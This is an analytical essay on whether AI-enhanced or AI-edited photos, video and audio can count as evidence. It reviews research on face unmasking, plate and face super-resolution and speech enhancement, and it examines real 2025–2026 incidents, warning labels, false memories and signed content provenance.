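Cooper and Farid (2026) tested whether commercial AI tools can unmask people, after internet users tried this on a photograph of a masked federal agent and named the wrong man. They took portraits of 400 people, removed everything below the bridge of the nose, and asked ChatGPT and Gemini to complete the faces. Grok completed 80 of the portraits through its website.

The researchers scored the results with ArcFace, a widely used face recognition program that rates the similarity of two faces on a scale from −1 to 1. Two good photographs of one person, taken in different places and lighting, averaged 0.71. Photographs of two different people of the same gender and race averaged 0.04. Compared with the true face, the completed faces averaged 0.34 for ChatGPT, 0.51 for Grok and 0.52 for Gemini, so they resembled the right person much more than a stranger would, but much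 less than a second photograph would.

This test was easy in one respect, because the completed face had the same pose and lighting as the original. Cooper and Farid therefore also collected press photographs of 91 US senators in real masks, had ChatGPT and Gemini remove the masks, and compared the results with the senators' official portraits. ChatGPT averaged 0.41 and Gemini 0.37.

Whether such a score counts as a match depends on the threshold. With a threshold that lets one pair of strangers in a hundred match, 8.1 per cent of the unmasked senators failed to match their own portraits. With a threshold that lets one pair in a million match, 52.3 per cent failed. Ordinary pairs of photographs almost never failed at either setting. A search of a million faces would wrongly match about 10,000 strangers at the looser threshold and about one at the stricter threshold, but the stricter search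 would miss the right person more than half the time.

The result also varied from run to run. When ChatGPT unmasked one senator 100 times, the scores ranged from 0.29 to 0.54. The strict threshold is roughly 0.4, judging by the averages and spreads that Cooper and Farid report, so the same photograph could match or fail depending on the run. Gemini's 100 versions scored from 0.21 to 0.36, so probably none of them would have passed.

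Cooper and Farid conclude that these tools are unsuitable for identifying people, and their results support that. But they give no score for the masked photographs before the edit, so it is unclear whether the editing helped or hurt. If ArcFace had given those photographs an average of 0.3 against the portraits, the invented mouths would have improved the match, whereas an average of 0.5 would mean they had worsened it. It is also unknown how much of the 0.41 came from the eyes, brows and forehead, which were already in the recording.

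The 8.1 and 52.3 per cent figures are also rates of missed matches. Cooper and Farid set the thresholds using pairs of ordinary photographs and didn't measure how often an unmasked face matches the wrong person, which is the error that would matter most to someone falsely accused. A tool that tends to draw average-looking mouths might produce faces that resemble many people. Senators are also easy subjects because, as the researchers acknowledge, a model may have seen many pictures of them in training. Results might be worse for the person in the street video.

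### Faces behind blur

Ugail, Alawar and colleagues (2025) got a much more encouraging result in *Latent Diffusion Based Face Enhancement Under Degraded Conditions for Forensic Face Recognition*, and they did score the unedited pictures. They damaged sharp photographs in seven ways, including blur, noise, repeated compression, and shrinking followed by enlargement. They then repaired them with a generative image editor adapted for faces, which they instructed to preserve the person's identity. ArcFace recognised 29.1 per cent of the faces before the repair and 84.5 per cent after it.

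Recognition rose from 4.8 to 90.5 per cent for evenly blurred faces, but only to 52.4 per cent for repeatedly compressed ones. This is roughly what one would expect if the editor was recovering detail. Blur mixes neighbouring pixels in a regular way, so the differences between faces become fainter but remain, whereas heavy compression discards many of them.

But the test set can't have been what Ugail and colleagues describe. They say they used two photographs each of 3,000 people from a collection called Labeled Faces in the Wild. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues, who introduced the collection in their report *Labeled Faces in the Wild*, write that it covers 5,749 people, only 1,680 of whom have two or more photographs.

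Every percentage in the breakdown by type of damage also corresponds to a whole number out of 21. For example, 4.8 per cent is 1 in 21, 52.4 is 11 in 21 and 90.5 is 19 in 21. That would be very unlikely with 3,000 people, so the breakdown probably comes from 21 faces. After repair, 15 of the 21 shrunken pictures matched, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 48 to 89 per cent. But none matched before repair, so such a large improvement is hard to put down to chance.

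The overall averages include undamaged originals, which scored 100 per cent before and after repair. Leaving them out lowers the average before repair much more (to about 21 per cent) than the average after it (to about 82 per cent), so including them understated the gain.

The matching rule is also puzzling. Ugail and colleagues counted a match when the similarity was at least 75 per cent, and every undamaged photograph passed. But Cooper and Farid used the same recognition program, and their pairs of good photographs had an average similarity of only 0.71. Perhaps Ugail and colleagues measured similarity on a different scale, or their pairs were more alike than two separate photographs usually are. About 98 per cent of the matches ArcFace reported after the repair were correct, up from 88 per cent before. But Ugail and colleagues don't report how many comparisons with strangers those figures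 are based on, so it is hard to predict the errors in a search of a large database.

Some of the improvement could come from the models replacing a blurred face with one memorized from their training data. Huang and colleagues drew on pictures from news articles on the web, and the people with two or more photographs are those who appeared in the news repeatedly. If a model was trained on web pictures, its training data may include many of these people, perhaps in the same photographs. Ugail and colleagues didn't test for this, which would require people whose pictures have never been online.

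### Restoring every face or only some

In *Does Head Pose Correction Improve Biometric Facial Recognition?* (2025), Norman and Farid ran a much larger test with an unedited baseline. They built line-ups from about 490,000 web photographs, mostly of celebrities. Each line-up held a second photograph of the person among five photographs that the software rated most similar to that person. ArcFace put the right photograph first in 89.5 per cent of line-ups, and an older program, FaceNet, did so in 73.0 per cent.

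Norman and Farid then processed the line-up photographs with a tool that turns faces towards the camera and fills in covered parts, followed by another that sharpens facial features. The pictures looked better, but ArcFace's accuracy fell to 77.8 per cent and FaceNet's to 68.7 per cent. ArcFace's accuracy was only 43.4 per cent with a different tool, which rebuilds the face as a three-dimensional model.

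Out of 1,000 line-ups, FaceNet got about 730 right and 270 wrong before the restoration. The restoration corrected 42.1 per cent of the wrong ones (114) but made 21.5 per cent of the right ones wrong (157). An investigator who knew which line-ups had failed could restore only those and raise FaceNet's accuracy to 84.4 per cent.

In a real case nobody knows which line-ups ArcFace will get wrong, so Norman and Farid trained another program to predict them. It correctly flagged 3,178 failures, and restoration fixed 221 of these. It also wrongly flagged 292 successes, and restoration spoiled 31. The net gain of 190 in a test of about 49,000 line-ups is roughly 0.4 of a percentage point. ArcFace's accuracy would rise from 89.5 to 92.8 per cent if the predictions were perfect, but Norman and Farid credit their method with that increase.

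### Plates with a known answer

Number plates allow a cleaner test because every plate has one right answer and celebrity doesn't matter. In *Toward Advancing License Plate Super-Resolution in Real-World Scenarios*, Nascimento, Lima and colleagues (2025) filmed cars on a Brazilian road and paired distant pictures of each plate with close-ups of the same plate. The close-ups showed the correct characters, and the blur in the other pictures came from real distance.

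Plate-reading software got all seven characters right on 2.2 per cent of the distant plates. After the best AI upscalers had processed the pictures, it got 29.9 per cent right, and combining its readings of five upscaled frames raised this to 42.3 per cent. On the close pictures, accuracy reached 85.2 per cent. Even with upscaling, about 58 per cent of the five-frame readings of distant plates contained at least one wrong character.

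These readings can help investigators who treat them as uncertain. At least five of the seven characters were right in 86.9 per cent of the five-frame readings. A plate with three letters and four digits has about 176 million possible values, but only 5,173 differ from a given reading in two characters or fewer. Police looking for the hatchback could start with that list, which would contain the right plate nearly nine times in ten, and narrow it by make and colour. They would have a weak case against a car identified only because its plate matched the software's reading.

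Real blur also appears to be much harder for upscalers to handle than artificial blur. One upscaler designed for plates had reached 93.9 per cent on artificially degraded pictures, but Nascimento and colleagues' version of it reached only 19.6 per cent on the road footage. Ugail and colleagues' 84.5 per cent also comes from artificial damage, which is another reason to treat it with caution.

*ICPR 2026 Competition on Low-Resolution License Plate Recognition* (Laroca, Nascimento and colleagues, 2026) describes a later contest in which 99 teams tried to read 3,000 distant plates from five frames each. The winners trained an upscaler and plate-reading software together and got 82.13 per cent of plates entirely right. The third-placed team trained its software to read the blurred frames directly, without an upscaler, and got 80.17 per cent. The small difference suggests that most of what the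 winners read was already in the frames and could be read without sharpening them first.

Besides accuracy, an investigator needs some indication of which readings are likely to be wrong. The third-placed system's average confidence was only 2.4 percentage points higher for correct readings than for wrong ones, so it was almost no help in spotting errors. The difference was 22.8 points for the seventeenth-placed system, which read 77.30 per cent of plates correctly. That system might well be more useful in a criminal case, despite being less accurate, because an examiner could set aside its doubtful readings.

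### How both kinds of result can hold

Processing can't add information about the scene, but it can help a reader detect what it would otherwise miss. Turgeman and Tirer point out that this is to be expected when a reader is trained on one kind of picture and given another, and the processing makes the new pictures more like the training pictures. This was true of the plate reader that failed on 98 per cent of distant plates, and probably of ArcFace with blurred faces. In both cases an editor could turn faint differences between plates or faces into differences that the reader had been trained to detect.

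A mask leaves almost nothing of that kind to recover, so the software has to guess the mouth. The visible half of the face gives some clues, such as the person's approximate age and build, so the guess may be better than chance. But those clues were already in the picture, and unless the model recognises the person, the drawn mouth adds only what the model has learned about faces in general. If the reader works best with complete faces, even a made-up mouth might raise the matching score by making the picture look more normal. It might equally make the face look more like somebody else's, as probably happened in many of Norman and Farid's spoiled line-ups.

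So the two views disagree less often than they seem to. When an upscaler recovers a character from blur, the output passes the dependence test and carries information. On both views, the drawn mouth is not independent evidence. A harder case is a model that is reliably right for a reason unrelated to the pixels.

Some of the contest's leading systems used the fact that Brazilian plates have letters and digits in fixed places. If a blurred character could be an 8 or a B and sits where only a digit can go, the software will print an 8. The 8 is almost certainly correct, but the image alone didn't establish it, and anyone with a list of plate formats could have reached the same answer. An examiner can give a court the rule as a separate reason for reading the character as an 8. If jurors saw only the printed 8, they would probably think the camera had recorded it.

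### Words that sound right

A single experiment on speech enhancement shows the same split. In *PASE*, Rong, Hu and colleagues (2025) added noise, and in some cases echo, to 1,000 recordings with known transcripts. They ran each recording through several enhancement tools and then through transcription software, and calculated the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words as a percentage of the words spoken. Another program estimated how natural each version would sound to listeners.

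| Recording | Word error rate (%) | Naturalness score |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy, with no enhancement | 14.35 | 1.44 |
| Adobe Enhance Speech (commercial) | 21.32 | 4.09 |
| StoRM (generative) | 45.94 | 2.55 |
| TF-GridNet (not generative) | 9.93 | 2.62 |
| PASE (generative) | 7.49 | 3.09 |
| Original clean speech | 2.60 | 3.26 |

Adobe's tool produced the most natural-sounding speech, scoring higher than the clean originals, yet the transcriber made about seven more errors per hundred words than it did with the noise left in. PASE, the researchers' own generative tool, halved the errors. It first cleans up the phonetic content with a model of how speech sounds fit together, and it separately takes details of the speaker's voice from the recording. A generative tool can therefore recover words as well as invent them.

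PASE had some advantage, because Rong and colleagues made the test recordings by the same procedure as its training recordings. The error counts also come from one transcription program, and people might understand the noisy originals better than it did. But the speech Adobe's tool produces sounds clean whether or not the words are right, so a juror would have little reason to suspect that "fine" might have been "sign".

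Asking people how good a recording sounds won't reveal whether an AI model has made up words. The *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025) reports that a generative model sometimes did this in heavy noise. Listeners preferred some generative systems to the best conventional one, but they rated only overall quality, so they had no good way to mark down a fluent recording with the wrong words. Generative models can also fill silences with speech-like sounds, according to *Are These Even Words?* (2025), which could matter if a case depends on whether somebody answered.

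### Changes nobody asked for

An edit can also damage the parts of a picture that did record the scene. Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, gave three prompted editors 84 portraits and 20 instructions, such as to show the person as a doctor or a wheelchair user. None of the instructions mentioned race, skin tone or gender. Two AI models compared the 5,040 results with the original portraits and judged that the editors had lightened the person's skin in 62 to 71 per cent of them, depending on the editor. The rate was 72 to 75 per cent for Black and Indian people and 44 per cent for White people.

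Human raters who checked 500 of the pictures found a smaller change in the same direction. On a scale where 3 means no change and higher numbers mean lighter skin, they gave the three editors averages of 3.18 to 3.22, while the AI models that rated the pictures gave averages of 3.46 to 3.64. The instructions also invited the editors to change a lot, and a request to sharpen the figure in the street video might change less. Still, a witness or a police appeal could rely on skin tone, and viewers who saw only the edited picture couldn't tell that the skin tone had changed.

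For the AI editor that altered people most, Seo and colleagues reduced the drift by adding a written description of the person's skin, nose, hair and other features. An AI model wrote each description from the original portrait. This remedy would be risky in an investigation, because the editor would presumably follow a mistaken description, or a detective's description of a suspect, just as closely.

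AI editors make the most unnecessary changes, relative to the size of the edit, when the edit is small. In *PaintBench*, Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026) gave 11 editors tasks with exactly one correct result, such as recolouring a triangle. When the task covered a large area, the editors typically changed one to eight times as many pixels as necessary. When it covered fewer than about 1,000 pixels, they changed 50 to 1,400 times as many as necessary. The pictures contained flat geometric shapes, so the figures may not apply to photographs. But a character on the hatchback's plate covers only about 60 pixels, and an editor told to sharpen just that character could well change the rest of the frame.

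### An experiment that could settle it

None of these studies makes all the comparisons a court would need. A better experiment would start with several hundred volunteers whose pictures have never been online. Researchers would film them at dusk from an upstairs window, some masked and some not, then photograph them properly.

They would prepare several versions of each frame: the original, a simple enlargement, and perhaps ten AI versions made from different random seeds. For masked faces, they would add a version with the mask area painted grey, to show how well the eyes and forehead alone can identify someone. Face recognition programs and ordinary people would try to match every version to the right person rather than to lookalikes, and rate their confidence. At least one program should have been trained on blurred and masked faces, so that the AI versions don't score better merely because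 the program is used to sharp, complete faces.

The comparisons would separate explanations that the existing studies do not. If the AI versions helped a program trained on sharp photographs but not one trained on poor ones, the editor would have made recorded detail easier to use without adding information the second program lacked. If matches to lookalikes rose as fast as matches to the right person, the tool would be producing plausible faces that had little to do with the individual. Repeating the test with celebrities would show how much the model's memory of famous faces contributes.

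People's answers might matter most for trials. If viewers of the AI versions became more confident without becoming more accurate, the detail would only seem to add evidence. If they became more accurate, the results would provide the likelihood ratio that an examiner needs to present with the picture.

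## Real edits judged by each test, with and without disclosure

Unlike researchers who test AI editors, people who come across an edited picture online usually don't know what the true face or number plate looked like. In five incidents from 2025 and 2026, however, reporters could work out what AI software had changed because the original photograph or other footage of the same event was public. The verdict on these pictures depends on which of the five tests is used, and the incidents also show how much a label or the original file helps.

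### Five edited pictures

On 22 January 2026 federal agents arrested Nekima Levy Armstrong, a civil rights lawyer, over a protest that had disrupted a church service in Saint Paul, Minnesota. Homeland Security Secretary Kristi Noem's account posted a photo of agents escorting her, her expression neutral. The Intercept's *White House Doctored Photo With AI* (2026) reports that about half an hour later the White House posted the photo, altered to show her weeping. The post didn't disclose the change, according to Khaleej Times' *White House X account alters protester photo to add tears* (2026). Brook and Raza's *Minnesota activist released after she catches White House manipulating images* (2026) reports that Levy Armstrong's husband filmed the arrest, and that she never appears to cry in more than seven minutes of video.

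Police in Westbrook, Maine, accidentally altered a photo of seized drugs. Reed reports in *Police department apologizes for sharing AI-altered photo of seized drugs* that in June 2025 an officer asked ChatGPT to add the department's patch to the photo. ChatGPT added the patch but also changed the packaging, and the department posted the picture on Facebook. When people complained that the lettering was gibberish, the department insisted that the photo was genuine and suggested that the packaging was foreign. About two hours later it admitted the mistake and published the original.

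In September 2025 a gunman killed the right-wing activist Charlie Kirk at a Utah university, and the FBI released grainy pictures of a person of interest. X users asked the site's chatbot, Grok, to sharpen them. PolitiFact reports that a Utah sheriff's office shared one of the results as a "much clearer image of the suspect", although it had a Grok watermark. DW's *Fact check* (2025) found that the sheriff's picture contained a watch and a bystander that weren't in the original. After police arrested a suspect, people compared his mugshot with the AI picture and claimed that the FBI had the wrong man because the ears and mouth were different.

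On 7 January 2026 a masked immigration agent shot and killed Renee Good in Minneapolis, and X users asked Grok to "unmask" the agent. Grok generated a face, which spread with the name Steve Grove. NPR's *AI images and internet rumors spread confusion about ICE agent* (2026) reports that people then directed their anger at at least two men with that name, the owner of a Missouri gun shop and the publisher of the *Minnesota Star Tribune*. News organisations identified the agent as somebody else. Cooper and Farid attribute the wrong name to the picture, but NPR couldn't immediately establish where the name came from.

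Later that month immigration agents in Minneapolis shot and killed a nurse, Alex Pretti, and somebody used AI to sharpen a frame of the video. Full Fact's *AI-enhanced image of Minneapolis shooting shared online* (2026) notes that one agent in the sharpened image has no head or hands. According to AFP's *'Misrepresent reality': AI-altered shooting image surfaces in US Senate* (2026), Senator Dick Durbin displayed the picture on the Senate floor while condemning the killing. Some social media users thought the object in Pretti's right hand was a weapon. Videos of the shooting show that it was a phone, though PolitiFact adds that Pretti did have a handgun, which agents removed after tackling him.

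### The verdicts

In this table, "yes" means the edited picture, posted without explanation, is still a record on that point. The table uses SWGDE's forensic conditions and the rules of a newsroom such as the AP.

| What a viewer might conclude | Dependence | Information | Shared rules | Meaning | Forensic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House: agents arrested her | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
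| White House: she wept | No | No | No | No | No |
| Westbrook: police seized bags of powder | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Westbrook: the packets had this lettering | No | No | No | Arguable | No |
| Kirk: the man wore a cap and sunglasses | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kirk: his face looked like this | Hardly | No | No | No | No |
| Masked agent: his mouth and chin looked like this | No | No | No | No | No |
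| Pretti: officers surrounded him | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Pretti: he held a gun | No | No | No | No | No |

Every edit fails under newsroom rules and forensic practice because both apply to the whole file. The AP bars its staff from using generative AI to add anything to a photo, so one invented watch disqualifies it. SWGDE's conditions require a log of the edits and a statement that the image was processed, and nobody supplied either. This seems harsh on the White House photo as evidence of an arrest that nobody disputes, but the Pretti picture shows why strictness can be useful. Its accurate parts, such as the officers around him, made the invented weapon easier to believe.

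The Westbrook picture fares best under the meaning test, because the post told the public about a drug seizure and the garbled packaging didn't change that message. On the EU's list, adding an object such as a police patch counts as minor if the meaning stays the same. But prosecutors had charged six people, and the garbling would matter a great deal to a lawyer who wanted to know whether the packets matched others from the same supplier. Durbin's spokesperson similarly called the Pretti picture "slightly edited", which fairly describes the edit's effect on the senator's argument but not on the argument about the gun.

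The White House's deputy communications director responded to criticism by writing that "the memes will continue". A meme comes with no promise of accuracy, so by this defence nobody presented the photo as a record. *The White House vows 'the memes will continue'* (Huamani, 2026) quotes Zach Henry, a Republican consultant who generally praised the White House's social media work. Henry said that people who spend all their time online would "instantly recognize it as a meme", but that their grandparents might not, because it looks real. Viewers who don't recognize the meme can still be misled. The caption also named Levy Armstrong and announced her arrest as a fact, which are good reasons to read the post as news. The White House's earlier cartoon-like images needed no such defence, since nobody would have mistaken them for photographs.

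Grok's sharpened image of the Kirk suspect shows that an invented face can also count in a suspect's favour. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a sharpened face looks unlike the mugshot in 70 of 100 cases when police have the right man, and in 95 of 100 when they have the wrong one. A mismatch is then only about 1.4 times as likely with the wrong man as with the right one. With two clear photographs the figures might be 2 and 95 in 100, which would make a mismatch nearly 48 times as likely with the wrong man. The people who accused the FBI of a mistake treated a mismatch with a sharpened face as if it were a mismatch between two clear photographs.

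The lower half of the face that Grok gave the masked agent fails every test. NPR published the picture next to the original frame to show what Grok had done. Because NPR didn't present it as a record of the agent's face, the picture isn't a fabrication in that article, and it is good evidence about Grok.

These five incidents became news because an edit went wrong. Fact-checkers have little reason to write about a brightened photo that misled nobody, so the incidents can't show how often AI edits do harm.

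### Whether an honest mistake is different from a lie

The tears in the White House photo were presumably deliberate, while the Westbrook officer only wanted to add a patch, but both pictures are equally worthless as evidence of the altered details. The edited photo would have shown Levy Armstrong crying whatever she had done, and the gibberish on the packets had nothing to do with what the real ones looked like. Once we know that software invented a detail, the editor's honesty affects only how much we should blame them. In *Horcasitas* the victim's sister openly said she had written her brother's words, and the appeals court still refused to let the video count.

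The editor's honesty matters more when we don't know which details have changed, because an accidental error can land anywhere, whereas a liar changes the detail in dispute. Suppose an honest editor's software gets the figure's hand in the street video right 95 times in 100, so a picture of an empty hand has a likelihood ratio of 19. A liar who wants the hand to look empty will always show it empty. If a tenth of the pictures come from such liars and we can't tell which, the ratio for all of them falls to about 6.6. Learning that a particular editor is honest brings the ratio for that editor's pictures back to 19. If we have the original, the editor's honesty no longer matters.

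Someone can honestly vouch for an altered image, so it is worth asking what they compared it with. The Westbrook department assured the public that "What you see is what was seized". It apparently believed this because it often comes across drug packaging with strange lettering, and it had not looked closely at the image. It could have checked the officer's original photo or the drugs themselves. The Sun Journal photographed the drugs on 1 July, the day of the denial and the apology, which gave readers a picture that had never been through ChatGPT.

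### Judging pictures by eye

Facebook users caught the Westbrook picture because of its lettering, but people can't count on such obvious mistakes. Henry Zhuhao Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to judge whether 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages were authentic or AI-generated. According to the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026), they did slightly but significantly worse than chance overall. They scored at about chance on images and audio and below chance on video and text.

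People were too ready to accept synthetic images and audio as genuine, and too ready to dismiss genuine video and text as fake. In a trial, these mistakes would help a party with a forged photograph or a defendant who falsely calls a real video a deepfake. Legal training made no difference. People were most confident about the type of material they judged least accurately, so a juror's or judge's confidence is a poor guide to whether they are right. Doing the task made people less confident, but the drop had little to do with how well each person had done.

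The participants had to judge whether material was authentic or AI-generated. A real photograph with one altered detail might be even harder to judge, because nearly everything in it is accurate. But a courtroom offers help that the participants didn't have, such as a witness who knows the room in the video. Wang, Cerrone and Sevier think judges should use that kind of help routinely. Their proposal builds on the two steps of draft Rule 901(c), starting with a specific reason to suspect AI. Courts would consider an item's history, technical screening and expert advice without relying on any one of them.

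### Edited pictures and memory

An edited picture can also change what a witness remembers. In *Synthetic Human Memories*, Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2024) showed 200 people 24 pictures for two minutes, then had them play Pac-Man for two minutes. A quarter of them then saw the same pictures again. The others saw a set in which AI had altered 12 of the pictures, AI videos made from the originals, or AI videos made from the altered set. The alterations included adding a military vehicle and changing a woman's expression.

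All participants then answered questions about the original pictures. On the 12 questions that mattered, people who had seen the originals twice gave an average of 2.3 false answers. Those who had seen the altered pictures gave 3.8, and those who had seen videos of the altered pictures gave 4.6. The video group was also more confident in its false memories, at 5.4 on a seven-point scale compared with 4.5 for people who saw only the originals.

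Some of this difference may be due to the comparison group seeing the right pictures again, which would have refreshed their memories. That can't explain all of it, because people who saw videos made from the unaltered pictures gave 2.8 false answers, compared with 4.6 for people who saw videos made from the altered ones. The experiment tested memory within minutes, so it can't show whether the false memories last.

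The second set of pictures carried the label "AI-enhanced image", and participants knew they would see filtered versions. The label evidently didn't prevent false memories. It may have reduced them, but we can't tell because nobody saw the altered pictures without it.

This affects the usual way of authenticating a recording. If the police show the resident the enhanced street video before taking a statement, the resident may sincerely remember seeing an empty hand and tell the court that the video is a fair picture of what happened. The court would then be checking the edit against a memory that the edit helped create.

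### What warnings do

Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, tested warnings on a minute-long video of a fictional official, John Carter, admitting in a bar that he had taken a bribe. One version was a deepfake that swapped one actor's face for another's, and one was an unedited recording. In a control version, noise from a slot machine covered the confession. The table shows the share of people who thought Carter was guilty and cited the video as a reason.

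| Warning before the video | Deepfake | Real video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| Deepfake videos exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| This video has been flagged as a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

Nearly half of the people who were specifically warned about the deepfake relied on it anyway. Among people who watched the control version, only 10.4 per cent thought Carter was guilty because of what they saw. In an earlier experiment with the same deepfake, 52 people who were specifically warned agreed that the video was fake, but 28 of them still used it as a reason to find Carter guilty.

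As the right-hand column shows, labelling the real video a deepfake cut the share of people who relied on it from 89.7 to 65.8 per cent, so a false label can damage good evidence. The groups had only 34 to 40 people each. The general warning's effect on the real video is clearer in the average ratings of guilt than in these percentages. Those ratings fell from 2.18 to 1.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, even though the warning didn't significantly increase people's suspicion that the video was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against general warnings for this reason.

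Carter wasn't a real person, and people may have treated his confession as part of a story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026), in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, reduced the problem a little by first giving people a written account of the case, though it was also fictional. In their deepfake, a supposed witness to a hit-and-run named a local politician as the driver. In two experiments with 1,250 people each, a specific warning made people less inclined to think the politician guilty, but they still thought so more than people who never saw the video. Warning people and also introducing the witness as somebody with fraud convictions removed only about half of the effect that the deepfake had when the witness was a respected doctor and there was no warning.

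Evidence about other kinds of label is mixed. *From AI labels to trust* found that labels made AI-generated videos seem less authentic but didn't directly change how far people trusted them or whether they meant to share them. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 94.6 per cent of people told that AI had written a political message believed the label, but it made no significant difference to how much the message persuaded them. That result is less worrying for photographs, because an argument about a policy can be sound whoever wrote it, but a picture of an event needs a connection with the event.

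Labelling some pictures also affects how people judge the rest. LeeYouk (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, describes a study in which labels on AI-generated images made people more likely to believe false claims shown with human-made pictures, and more doubtful of true claims shown with labelled ones. LeeYouk also cites an audit of four social media platforms, in which only 61 per cent of test uploads that carried standard signals of AI origin got a label. Platforms had labelled only 33 per cent of the deepfakes that experts found in a separate sample.

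A label on the Pretti picture that said "edited with AI" would have been true but not very helpful, because it would have cast as much doubt on the officers as on the gun. LeeYouk built a more precise alternative, in which people who post a picture mark the regions AI changed and explain why, and viewers can blur those regions. In a trial with 15 people posting and 15 viewing, the viewers used the explanations to judge the posts, but liking a disclosure didn't consistently make them trust what the picture showed. That is sensible, since an honest disclosure that software drew the gun gives viewers no reason to believe the gun was there.

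The system depends on people recognising which edits to mention. In LeeYouk's preliminary interviews, one person who made financial content for Instagram had never disclosed using generative fill to fit magazine pictures to a layout, because the edit seemed too minor.

### Having the original

A label can only reduce the weight people give an invented detail. If it works perfectly, viewers of the street video will correctly treat the empty hand as no evidence, but they still won't know what the hand held. Any evidence the recording holds is in the original file, because processing can't add information about the scene.

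The original also has to reach the people who see the edit. Noem's account had posted the unaltered arrest photo before the White House posted the altered one. The FBI's pictures of the Kirk suspect were public when people compared the mugshot with Grok's version. DW notes that only one of the six showed his face from the front, and he was wearing a cap and sunglasses, so it couldn't have helped much with the comparison. People may have preferred the AI version because it seemed to show what he looked like. Putting the original and the edit side by side, as NPR did, makes it much harder to mistake one for the other.

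Technical checks can mislead people who don't have the original. The Intercept ran the crying photo through a tool that looks for SynthID, a hidden watermark that Google's AI tools put into images. The first test indicated that Google's AI had altered the photo, but a later one indicated that it was authentic. Google said it was trying to understand the discrepancy. If there had been no other photo and no video of the arrest, the later result would have seemed to be evidence that the tears were real.

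### Signed edit histories

*Content Credentials* are meant to keep a file's history attached to it. Under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a camera or editing program adds a list of statements to a file about how it was made and whether, where and how it was edited, then signs the list with a cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature, which stops matching if somebody tampers with the list. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) assesses the system for Microsoft, which helped found the coalition.

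A valid signature shows who vouches for the list and that nobody has altered it since. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) points out that it doesn't show that the event in the picture happened. For example, a camera could correctly sign a video of a staged accident. The signer may also add the history later, and then it is only as reliable as the signer. Young and colleagues warn that an ordinary offline camera can't give highly reliable results unless secure hardware protects the signing process. The latest version of the standard gives signing certificates different security levels, so checking tools can tell strong signatures from weak ones.

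A missing history shows very little, because old cameras never recorded one and platforms often remove it. In January 2026 Jeremy Carrasco, who debunks AI videos online, told Huamani that he didn't expect wide adoption of the system for at least another year. Young and colleagues suggest adding an invisible watermark that lets a checker find a copy of the history after someone strips it from the file.

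Young and colleagues also describe "reversal" attacks, which make genuine material look synthetic or synthetic material look genuine. For instance, the hatchback's driver could use an AI tool to change a patch of sky in the resident's video and then post it. The video's signed history would correctly report an AI edit, and people might dismiss the whole video. To guard against this, they want checking tools to show where the picture was edited and, if possible, to include thumbnails of its source files.

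Both ideas would help with a pasted arm, because the marked region would cover the arm and leave out the cyclist. They would help less with a prompted edit, which regenerates the whole frame, so an accurate map would mark everything. The thumbnail could still expose a large change, such as the tears on Levy Armstrong's face. But shrinking a frame from 1,920 pixels wide to 320 would reduce a six-by-ten-pixel character on the hatchback's plate to about one pixel wide and less than two high. Somebody would still need the full original to tell whether that character was an 8 or a B.
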